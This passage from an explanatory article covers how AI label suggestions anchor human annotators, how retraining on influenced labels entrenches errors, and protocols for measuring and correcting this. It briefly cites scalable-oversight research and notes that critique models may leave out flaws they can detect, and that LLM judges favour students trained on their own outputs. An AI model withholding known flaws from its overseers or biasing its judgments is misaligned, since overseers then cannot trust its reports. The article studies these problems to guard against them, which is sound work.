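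The fall from 60% to 42% in the first example could also be an improvement. Suppose answer A is better written but contains a bug, and 60% of raters prefer it because they miss the bug. If a critique points out the bug and 30% of those raters switch to B, A's share falls to 42%. The labels are the same as if raters had blindly copied a suggestion, but here they train the reward model to score working code higher.

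The main argument for assistance is that raters miss flaws without it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors missed many bugs even with almost an hour per review, mainly because they made too few comments or lacked knowledge of particular software. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that supervising a system becomes harder as its abilities move further beyond the supervisor's, so they plan to use AI systems to help with oversight. If unaided raters can't recognise a flaw, comparing their labels with assisted ones can show how much the help changed the labels, but not whether the assisted labels are right.

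The argument is stronger for critiques than for a suggested winner. Saunders and colleagues point out that checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. A rater can run the line of code that a critique identifies, but a marked winner gives them nothing specific to test. Quoted evidence also helped participants in the fact-checking experiment, whereas verdicts misled them. The advantage is smaller for matters of taste, because a complaint that an answer is too blunt may change a rater's preference without giving them anything to verify.

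Even good critiques can mislead raters by leaving out flaws. Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggest that their models could detect some flaws that the critiques did not mention. A rater who sees three real faults listed for A and none for B may choose B without checking it for faults, even if B is worse.

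## What happens when a model is retrained on labels it influenced

In many projects, developers retrain the assisting model on its suggested labels after annotators correct them, then use it to suggest labels for the next batch. If annotators leave some of the model's errors in place, the retrained model can learn those errors and suggest them again.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, built this loop into a tool for marking the parts of flowcharts and phone screenshots. In each round, a model drafts annotations for five images, a person corrects them, and the software retrains the model on all the images so far. On the screenshots, people accepted none of the model's proposals unchanged in the first round and 77% by the twentieth. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the model was learning the task or people were getting used to its mistakes.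 The model also became more accurate at finding objects in held-out images, which favours the explanation that it was learning, if the reference labels for those images did not depend on its drafts.

### Two versions of the loop

Let h now be the share of unassisted annotators who would give a certain label to a certain kind of item, and let b_t be the model's probability for that label in round t. Suppose that annotators copy the suggestion with probability a and otherwise judge alone, and that the next model learns the resulting share of labels exactly.

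Suppose first that the software draws each suggestion at random from the model's probabilities, so a model that gives the label a probability of 60% suggests it for 60% of such items. Then

b_(t+1) = a·b_t + (1 − a)h

Subtracting h from both sides gives

b_(t+1) − h = a(b_t − h)

The gap between the model and the unassisted annotators is therefore multiplied by a in each round. If a is 0.3, a gap of 20 percentage points falls to 6 points and then to 1.8. If a is 0.9, the gap takes seven rounds to fall by half. Anchoring slows the correction and stops it only if annotators copy the model's label every time. Retraining can also make a good model worse. A model that starts at 90% on a correct label falls toward 70% if only 70% of unassisted annotators would give that label.

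Labelling software usually shows the model's most probable label instead. With two possible labels, the software suggests the one in question whenever b_t is above one half, and then

b_(t+1) = a + (1 − a)h

When b_t is below 0.5, the software suggests the other label, and the next value is (1 − a)h. The table shows a model that starts at 0.60 for a label that only 40% of unassisted annotators would give.

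| Round | Sampled suggestion, a = 0.3 | Most probable label, a = 0.3 | Most probable label, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

In the third column, the model stays at 0.58 and keeps suggesting a label that most annotators would not have chosen. This happens whenever the copied labels keep the share above one half:

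a + (1 − a)h > 0.5, which means that a > (0.5 − h) / (1 − h)

If 40% of unassisted annotators would give the label (h = 0.4), the threshold is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. It rises to 0.375 if only 20% would, and to 0.5 if none would. The pathology experts copied false marks 66 to 78% of the time, so an error copied that often could persist through retraining even if nobody would make it without assistance.

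The result also depends on where the model starts. With a = 0.3, a model that starts at 0.45 instead of 0.60 settles at 0.28. Two projects with the same codebook and equally careful annotators could therefore end up with opposite labels if they began with different models.

### What the calculation leaves out

The copying rate probably varies across annotators and items. Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable views of AI left more errors uncorrected, and annotators may also copy more when an item is hard. On hard items, h is often near one half, where the threshold is lowest, so an average copying rate can obscure the items most at risk.

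Real projects tend to keep older labels when they retrain. Labels made before the first model slow the drift, but influenced labels may eventually outnumber them. A model also generalises between similar items, so correcting one kind of item may remove an error in another, or an uncorrected error may spread. Majority voting can strengthen an error whose rate is already above one half.

### How retraining enlarges a skew

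The model in the calculation reproduces the labels it learns from, but real models can exaggerate imbalances in them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of pictures of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which are which. A model that always gives the most probable label calls everyone a nurse. If the model instead samples labels in proportion to their probabilities, it calls two thirds of them nurses, so it mislabels some individuals but leaves the proportions unchanged.

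If each retraining adds an error δ in the same direction, the gap settles at δ / (1 − a) instead of shrinking to zero, because each round multiplies the gap by a and then adds δ. An added error of 2 points leads to a lasting gap of 2.9 points when a is 0.3, and 20 points when a is 0.9.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit of the same form for a loop without anchored annotators. In each round, people label m new items without suggestions, the model labels k others that nobody checks, and developers retrain the model on everything. If each model's bias stays within δ of the bias in its training data, the total shift is at most

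(m + k) / m × δ

The model's share of the new labels, k / (m + k), replaces the copying rate. The limit is twice δ if the model labels half of the new items and five times δ if it labels 80%.

In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.3 points when it supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the model had more data, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the shift.

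The second experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 95% when humans supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied a fifth. With an initial error of 20 points, the theoretical limit allowed a shift past 100%, so the limit was useless. Fresh human labels kept the loop stable when the retrained model reproduced its data well, but had little effect when the model exaggerated a skew from the start.

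Noise in the labels can cause this exaggeration. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces, shown for half a second, looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people classified 53% as "more sad". A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as "more sad". When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with a 3-percentage-point tilt toward "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it classified every group as "sad". Random labels gave the network no pattern to learn, so it was most accurate when it always chose the more common label.

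### Annotators who absorb the model's bias

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether the network's bias would affect people's own judgment. A new group of 50 people first judged faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed.

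Participants' first answers, given before they saw the network's judgment of those faces, also shifted. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. When the network's answers were presented as another person's, the share reached only 55%. People who knew they were seeing answers from real people, and were, showed no significant shift. Asking annotators to answer before they see a suggestion can therefore protect a label from that suggestion, but not from what they have learned from earlier ones.

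This result undermines the assumption that h is fixed. Suppose suggestions are sampled, a is 0.7, and the annotators' unassisted judgment moves a tenth of the way toward the model in each round. If the model starts at 0.60 and the annotators start at 0.40, they converge at 0.45. Comparing the model at that point with labels the same annotators make without suggestions would show no difference, although both have moved. To detect the shift, a project would need labels from people who had not worked with the model, or labels the annotators made before they started working with it.

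The influence can also help. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage made their estimates too high. Participants reported that it influenced them less than the accurate one did, although the researchers measured equal influence from both.

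The researchers did not train another network on the influenced answers, so the experiments cover only part of the labelling loop. The experiments also used quick perceptual judgments, which people may revise more easily than an interpretation of a text they have read carefully.

### Loops that improve and loops that deteriorate

The effect of repeated retraining depends on whether people improve on the model's suggestions. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) compares the quality of a model's answers with the quality of the answers people give after seeing them. The next model improves if people's answers are better and it learns them perfectly, but deteriorates if they are worse. Quality stops changing when people's answers are only as good as the model's, which can happen at several levels of quality, some much lower than others. A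 company that checks its model only against people's assisted answers can't tell which level it has reached.

To estimate these effects, Sühr and colleagues had people choose which of 18 items to pack to maximize their total value within a weight limit. Unlike with most labels, the quality of each answer was known, and they measured it as a percentage of the best possible total value. People scored 90.9% without suggestions, 89.4% with suggestions from the weakest model (which itself scored 72%), and 92.6% with suggestions from the best model (which scored 92.0%).

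If a company started with the weakest model and each new model exactly matched people's assisted answers, the second model would therefore reach about 89%, and later ones would settle near 92%. Poor suggestions did little lasting harm in this task. But participants could see the total value of both their own answer and the model's, whereas annotators rarely have a score that shows which label is better. Some participants still submitted answers worse than the model's. The researchers inferred this sequence of results from separate groups and did not retrain a model on their answers.

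Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop in which retraining makes a model worse. They trained models to predict death using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it may offer comfort instead of treatment, and the patient may die because of that. The record then makes the wrong prediction look correct. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't change the outcome in the simulation, because the patient receives treatment and dies anyway.

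Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the other 900. If every false alarm led to a death, the next model's training data would contain 280 deaths instead of 100. If doctors followed only half of the false alarms, and each of those led to a death, it would contain 190. In the simulation, the false alarm rate kept rising as the researchers retrained the models, but it rose more slowly when doctors trusted the models less.

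One model's AUROC, a common measure of performance, hardly changed even though its false alarm rate rose. This happened because the model still ranked patients in much the same order but classified more of them as likely to die.

Adam and colleagues describe the simulation as a worst case, since doctors would not withdraw treatment from every patient the model flagged. It also differs from annotation, where a wrong label leaves the text or image unchanged and someone can correct the label later. In the hospital example, the prediction changes what happens to the patient, so checking the record would only confirm that the patient died.

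### The difference from model collapse

In model collapse, generative models trained on text or images from earlier models gradually produce less varied output, because anything rare that one model happens not to generate is missing from the next model's training data. In a labelling loop, the texts and images can all be real, and only their labels depend on the model.

Annotators who sometimes judge alone can also bring back a label that the model has stopped suggesting. Suppose a label belongs on 2% of items, and a model samples suggestions at that rate for a batch of 100. The model has a 13% chance of never suggesting the label. If annotators copy every suggestion and the next model learns only from that batch, the label disappears permanently. If they copy 90% of the time and judge the rest themselves, some will eventually give the label again.

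Another of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments is closer to model collapse, because the language model GPT-2 wrote 80% of the new sentence endings in each round. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable wording. People wrote the other 20% in both cases, so this share of new human text was not enough by itself to prevent repetition.

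### Checks from inside and outside the loop

A model that checks for labeling errors can miss those preserved by the retraining loop if it learns from the same labels. Zhang and colleagues' tool includes a second model that flags suspicious annotations for another review. Its developers train this model by treating accepted annotations as correct and altering some of them. This can help it find misplaced boxes and accidental mislabels, but if annotators regularly accept the same wrong label, the model learns to treat that label as correct.

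A loop can also form without retraining. *CALICO* (2026) describes a tool in which experts comment on a language model's draft labels, and the software turns their comments into general rules for later prompts. An expert who has come to accept the model's reading of an ambiguous label could turn it into a rule that affects every later draft. As a partial safeguard, the tool shows users each proposed change to the prompt and saves only those they approve.

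Another language model may not provide an independent check either. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained smaller "student" models on each one's answers. The three models then judged the students' work. In most comparisons, judges favoured the students trained on their own answers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with students built on the small model Mistral, the average bias score was 23.6%, about what would result if each judge preferred its own student 62% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such bias when compared with each other.

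The bias was smaller when the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers but wasn't the same model. It was 8.9% for another model in the same series and 2.8% for a more distant member of the same family. The bias was also smaller, at 5.2%, when GPT-4o and Gemini supplied preference labels for the students' training instead of written answers. These results show that a judge related to the assisting model may reward features that model passed on through the training data. They don't measure anchoring, because the loop has no human annotator and runs only once.

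Data from outside the feedback loop reduced the problem in several of these studies. Li and colleagues adjusted a judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which lowered a measure of its bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt did not help. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, false alarms rose more slowly when the training data included records from before the model could influence outcomes. Of the remedies they tested, discarding every new record for which the model had predicted death worked best, although this also removes patients whose deaths it predicted correctly.

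Developers may need many fresh labels if they simply mix them with the rest. If annotators label a share c of the items without suggestions, the average copying rate falls from a to a(1 − c). In the example with h = 0.4 and a = 0.3, they would have to label more than 44% of the items this way before the wrong label lost its majority. A smaller share would be enough if developers gave the unassisted labels more weight in training.

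## Labelling protocols that detect and limit anchoring

A label copied from a suggestion looks the same in the data file as one the annotator chose independently, so a project can't measure anchoring from its finished labels alone. It has to withhold or vary some suggestions during labelling.

### Control arms and how large they need to be

The model should also label the items in the control arm, where annotators see no suggestions, so that the project can measure how often annotators choose the model's label without seeing it. If they choose it for 40% of the items with hidden suggestions and 50% of those with visible ones, showing the suggestions has raised agreement by ten percentage points.

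A control arm that is too small can easily miss a real difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 40% and 50%, n is 385. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390, and also the other figures in this table:

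| Adoption without the display | Adoption with the display | Labels needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 1,530 |
| 40% | 50% | 390 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 40% | 80% | 23 |

A few dozen suggestions per arm would therefore reveal a shift as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found.

The formula assumes that labels are independent, but one annotator's labels tend to be correlated. If some people always see suggestions and others never do, the project has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's labels. With a ρ of 0.05, the 390 labels become 760 if each person labels 20 items, and about 4,270 if each labels 200. Recruiting more annotators therefore helps more than collecting more labels from the same ones. Fogliato and colleagues collected about 25,000 answers in their X-ray experiment, but from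 only 19 radiologists. They estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the program.

Hiding suggestions on a random tenth of each annotator's items avoids most of this problem, because it compares the same person's labels with and without suggestions. But annotators may carry over what they have learned from earlier suggestions, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. To detect that, a project also needs some annotators who never see the model's labels.

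Projects that display a mark only above a confidence threshold can look for its effect without a control arm. They can estimate how much the chance of giving a label jumps at the threshold, after allowing for its gradual rise with confidence. Fogliato and colleagues did this with the red triangle in their X-ray experiment. The check needs many items near the threshold and doesn't measure the mark's effect away from it.

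### Planted errors, second models and logs

A control arm shows that suggestions changed the labels, but not whether annotators catch wrong suggestions. To measure that, a project can plant wrong suggestions, called seeded errors, on items with known answers. If annotators leave 40 of 100 seeded errors in place, the undercorrection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Some of those 40 items may be hard even without a wrong suggestion, so other annotators should label the same items without suggestions.

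Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, an LLM judge copied a model's real mistakes more often than random wrong labels. People may do the same, so a second model's mistakes probably make better planted errors. The project has to replace the labels on these items afterwards, and annotators who notice the errors may start checking everything more carefully.

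If nobody knows the right answers, the project can use the test described earlier, in which the software randomly shows each annotator one of two models' suggestions. Only items on which the models disagree are informative, so if the models agree on 80% of 2,000 items, the project gets 400 useful comparisons. The test can't detect when annotators copy errors that both models make.

Labelling projects should log each suggestion, whether the annotator saw it, the annotator's first label, every change, and the times, since logging costs almost nothing. A log can show that an annotator accepted 300 suggestions in a row, but a careful annotator will also accept long runs if most suggestions are right. Response times may not show which annotators are checking the suggestions, since Beck and colleagues' participants spent equally long on right and wrong ones.

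All these checks are easier to interpret with a test set that people labelled without suggestions. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used one to evaluate a procedure for transcribing French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two people independently transcribed a page of 76 entries without a model's help and then reconciled their versions. Such a set can be small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, where labelling without suggestions took about 50% longer, hiding the model's labels for a quarter of the last 160 texts would have added only about 12% to the time spent on all 160.

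### Asking for the annotator's label first

Annotators can't anchor on a suggestion they haven't seen, so the simplest remedy is to ask for their label before revealing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* used this approach at Duolingo, a language-learning software company, to label what short sentences reveal about their speakers, such as age or diet. One annotator per language labelled the sentences. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and some of the sentences where the annotator and a model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

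The model was useful as a second reader because annotators overlook sentences that deserve a label. Judged by the revised labels, annotators in an earlier round had rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most labels they had missed a large share of the sentences that deserved it, often about half. The team did not measure whether the order reduced anchoring. GPT-4o could also have influenced the annotators indirectly, because the team had used it to find patterns in example sentences when expanding the guidelines.

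Experiments that compared the two orders mostly found less influence when the suggestion came second. Radiologists in the X-ray study reported 71% of the findings the program had flagged when they saw the flags from the start, and 65% when they answered first. The difference came mainly from findings not critical to the animal's health (76% and 65%), while for critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) reports that an AI summary moved people's product ratings more when they read it before other users' reviews than after them.

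Asking for an answer first doesn't necessarily take longer. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds for radiologists who answered first and 139 for the others, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The bigger drawback is that people may ignore good suggestions, as these radiologists did when they kept nearly all their first answers. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites other studies in which experts who answered first made less use of an AI's advice even when it was more accurate. It also cites one that found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders.

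The first answer probably has to be recent to have this effect. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the pathology experts saw the AI's estimates two weeks after making their own, which they may have forgotten by then. On average, their second estimates were 51% of the way from their first ones to the AI's, whether following the AI made them more accurate or less.

### Choosing where suggestions appear

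A project can save reviewing time by revealing the model's label only when it differs from the one the annotator has already given. But the project should check some of the labels on which the two agree, because they may share an error. In the earlier example of an annotator who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 74 of every 100 items, and both are wrong on 2 of those 74. A random sample of 110 labels on which they agree has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

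Yi's procedure instead has two models transcribe each name or address. The program accepts the transcription if the models agree; otherwise, a person looks at the original page and both versions. Yi argues that showing the person two conflicting outputs reduces anchoring, but did not test this. Some of the displays of contrasting answers and arguments described earlier reduced the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones.

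In a test on about 380 fields, two separate pairs of models each worked with a person, and a final reviewer settled the remaining differences. Yi estimates that two models would agree on the same wrong answer in fewer than 1 in 250 fields if their errors were independent. Multiplying the limits for the two pairs gives fewer than 1 error in 25,000 fields for the whole procedure, but two errors remained among the 380. This calculation leaves out human mistakes, such as one person leaving an entire entry blank. The models' errors may also not be independent, since both models may misread the same smudged words. If the second model repeated 20% of the first one's errors, the pair would agree on a wrong answer in about 1 in 57 fields.

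Another option is to hide suggestions when the model's confidence is low. Annotators then can't copy its labels on the items where it makes the most mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, an annotator who copied half of all suggestions was right 82.3% of the time. Hiding the 300 low-confidence suggestions would raise this to 85.3%. The evidence from real tasks is indirect. Jain and colleagues' raters were more accurate than the fact-checking program on sentences where its confidence was low, and seeing its verdicts did not make them more accurate overall. With this method, annotators can still copy the model's high-confidence mistakes, and they lose help on the items that may need the most time.

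### Making annotators stop and think

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while correcting it takes several. Software could make both take equal effort, for example by leaving every box empty and requiring annotators to select a label even when they agree. This removes the incentive to accept too quickly, but the suggestions then save less time. Schroeder and colleagues' text display worked roughly this way, and its suggestions still had a large influence. Beck and colleagues tested the opposite case and found that extra work for corrections made people correct less.

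Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick decisions to make people think them through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce the meal's carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures. Depending on the forcing design, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

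| Choice of the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced copying of wrong suggestions, but participants still did much worse on pictures with wrong suggestions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing would therefore help more with a worse model, and could lower accuracy with a better one.

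None of the three designs was significantly better than the others. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to trust and prefer the designs with which they did worse when the AI was wrong. When participants had to get both ingredients right, only those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited significantly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can reduce performance. This is a particular concern for someone labelling hundreds of items a day.

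Forcing may work less well when annotators write text instead of choosing a label. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large company to write answers to personnel questions, which could be used to train a chatbot. In four of each person's eight tasks, the AI's draft contained claims that the company's documents did not support. Depending on the group, the forcing function made people write their own answer first, read the document first, or see which sentences resembled the draft.

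The forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from false drafts. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Annotators could similarly keep their own label and add the model's, but only if the task allows several labels.

### Warnings, rules and training

Warnings about anchoring are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they reduce it in people. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts mark which of 13 topics appeared in each section of 12 school improvement plans. Analysts worked without help on some plans, with a language model's suggestions on others, and with both suggestions and a warning on the rest. They agreed with the model 54.6% of the time without suggestions, 73.4% with suggestions,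 and 71.4% with suggestions and the warning, so the warning removed only about a tenth of the increase.

The analysts had drawn up the list of topics from 11 other plans. The model proposed eight topics. Two analysts working alone found 15, two given the model's list found eight, and two given the list and a warning found 11. The warning may have encouraged the last pair to look further, but two people per group is too few to tell.

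The effect on the final results is also uncertain. None of the 13 topics became significantly more or less common with suggestions, but with only six analysts, the study could easily have missed a change. Analysts can also move toward a model's suggestions without changing the totals, by adding a topic to one paragraph and dropping it from another. They always labelled the plans that carried the warning last, so practice could have hidden or exaggerated the warning's effect. Warnings worked better on some language models used as judges, but that is no reason to expect the same of people.

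Choosing annotators who resist anchors is difficult because researchers have no reliable way to measure susceptibility. Choosing people who know the task is more practical, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. Projects can also train people in the rules they most often misapply, such as the definitions in Beck and colleagues' task.

Annotators who seem anchored are sometimes unsure of the rules. After *WhoSaidIt* revised its guidelines, the new labels for male speakers agreed closely with the old ones in Japanese and Italian but hardly at all in English and Chinese. The old guidelines left unclear whether a sentence such as "My wife is smart" identifies the speaker as a man. Under the new ones, annotators should not infer a speaker's gender from that of a partner. An annotator who knows this rule has a reason to reject the suggested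 label "male" for that sentence and doesn't have to guess.

### Correcting estimates with an unassisted sample

If a project only needs to know how common a label is, it can correct the total without finding every individual error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) sets out a method that combines many machine labels with a small sample that people also labelled. For a simple percentage, the calculation is

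corrected rate = machine's rate on the other items + (human rate − machine's rate on the sample)

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments for toxicity, and people label a random 500 of them without seeing its labels. On the other 9,500, the model labels 30% toxic. On the 500, the model labels 155 toxic (31%) and people label 110 (22%). The corrected rate is 30% + (22% − 31%), or 21%.

The gain in precision depends on how well the machine's labels predict the human ones. If the model wrongly flagged 55 of the 500 comments and missed 10, the margin of error is 3.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the human sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the machine's labels by an adjustable weight. With any fixed weight, the estimate is correct on average even if the model is biased. The best weight here is about 0.6, which reduces the margin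 to 2.7 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by roughly R², the share of variation in the human labels that the model explains. R² is 0.47 in this example, so the model's labels replace almost half of the human ones.

The correction fails if the people who label the sample see the model's suggestions. If they copied half of them, the human rate would rise from 22% to 26.5%, and the corrected rate would become 25.5%. The margin of error would shrink to 2.4 points because the human labels would differ less from the model's. The estimate would look more precise despite being further from the truth, and the problem couldn't be detected from the calculation.

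*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, for projects that use the labels in a regression, such as one testing whether toxic comments get more replies. The project must know each item's chance of being selected for human labelling. It can then sample difficult items more often and give each one less weight. Both methods correct statistical estimates but leave the errors in individual labels.

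In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to training chatbots on preference labels. They calculate the training loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the labels, on a large set of AI-labelled pairs. They then measure how much the AI labels distort this loss on a smaller set with both AI and human labels, and subtract that distortion.

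To test the method, they reversed 40% of the preference labels at random, restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs, and trained models to write positive film reviews. A model trained on this mixture without the correction beat the starting model in 83.9% of comparisons. With the correction, the figure was 93.3%, close to the 96.1% for a model trained on entirely correct labels. But the "human" labels in this test came from GPT-4o-mini, and anchoring pushes labels toward particular answers instead of reversing them at random. The method could in principle correct labels from anchored annotators if other people labelled some of the same pairs without suggestions.

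### A protocol for 10,000 items

The following protocol suits a team that wants to save time with suggestions and still measure their effect. The numbers are illustrative. A frozen version of the model first labels all 10,000 items and records its confidence.

A program then draws 1,000 items at random as a reference set. Two annotators who never see suggestions label each of them, and a third person settles the differences without knowing who gave which label. This group finishes first, because the planted errors need known answers. A separate main group then labels all 10,000 items, including the reference set, as follows:

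| Items | How the program chooses them | What the main group sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | The model's confidence is lowest | No suggestion |
| 1,000 | At random from the other 8,000 | No suggestion (control arm) |
| 100 | At random from reference items among the remaining 7,000 | A wrong suggestion taken from a second model's mistakes where possible |
| 6,900 | The rest | The model's label as plain text, with no box ticked in advance |

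The reference set, the control arm, the planted errors and the order of items are randomized. Every annotator in the main group gets the same mix.

Annotators know that some suggestions are wrong, but the main group does not know which suggestions are planted or which items belong to the reference set. Nobody sees other people's labels while labelling.

The log contains the model and codebook versions, every suggestion and its confidence, whether the annotator saw it, the annotator's identity, each label and change, and timestamps. Annotators also report any other tools they used.

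Teams using this protocol report how often annotators choose the suggested label with and without the display, how often they undercorrect and overcorrect, the size of the reference set, and how common each label is before and after correction. They measure the model's accuracy only on the reference set.

The control arm can detect a difference in adoption of about five points. The project should check the results after the first 1,000 items and turn off suggestions for any label on which annotators miss more errors than a limit set in advance. It should also compare the main group's control labels with the reference labels early and late in the work. If they agree less later on, the main group may be starting to label the way the model does.

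To correct the frequencies, the project compares the main group's labels with the reference labels on the same items, excluding items with planted errors. This leaves about 600 of the 700 reference items, all with genuine suggestions, so each gets a weight of 7/6. The training data includes the other 9,000 labels but not the reference set.

At the earlier example's rates of 50 seconds per item without a suggestion and 24 with one, the main group needs about 88 hours and the reference group 28, plus time to settle differences. Labelling everything once without suggestions would take 139 hours, and showing suggestions on every item with no checks would take 67. At this scale, the checks take up most of the time saved by using suggestions, but a project with 100,000 items could keep the reference set at 1,000.
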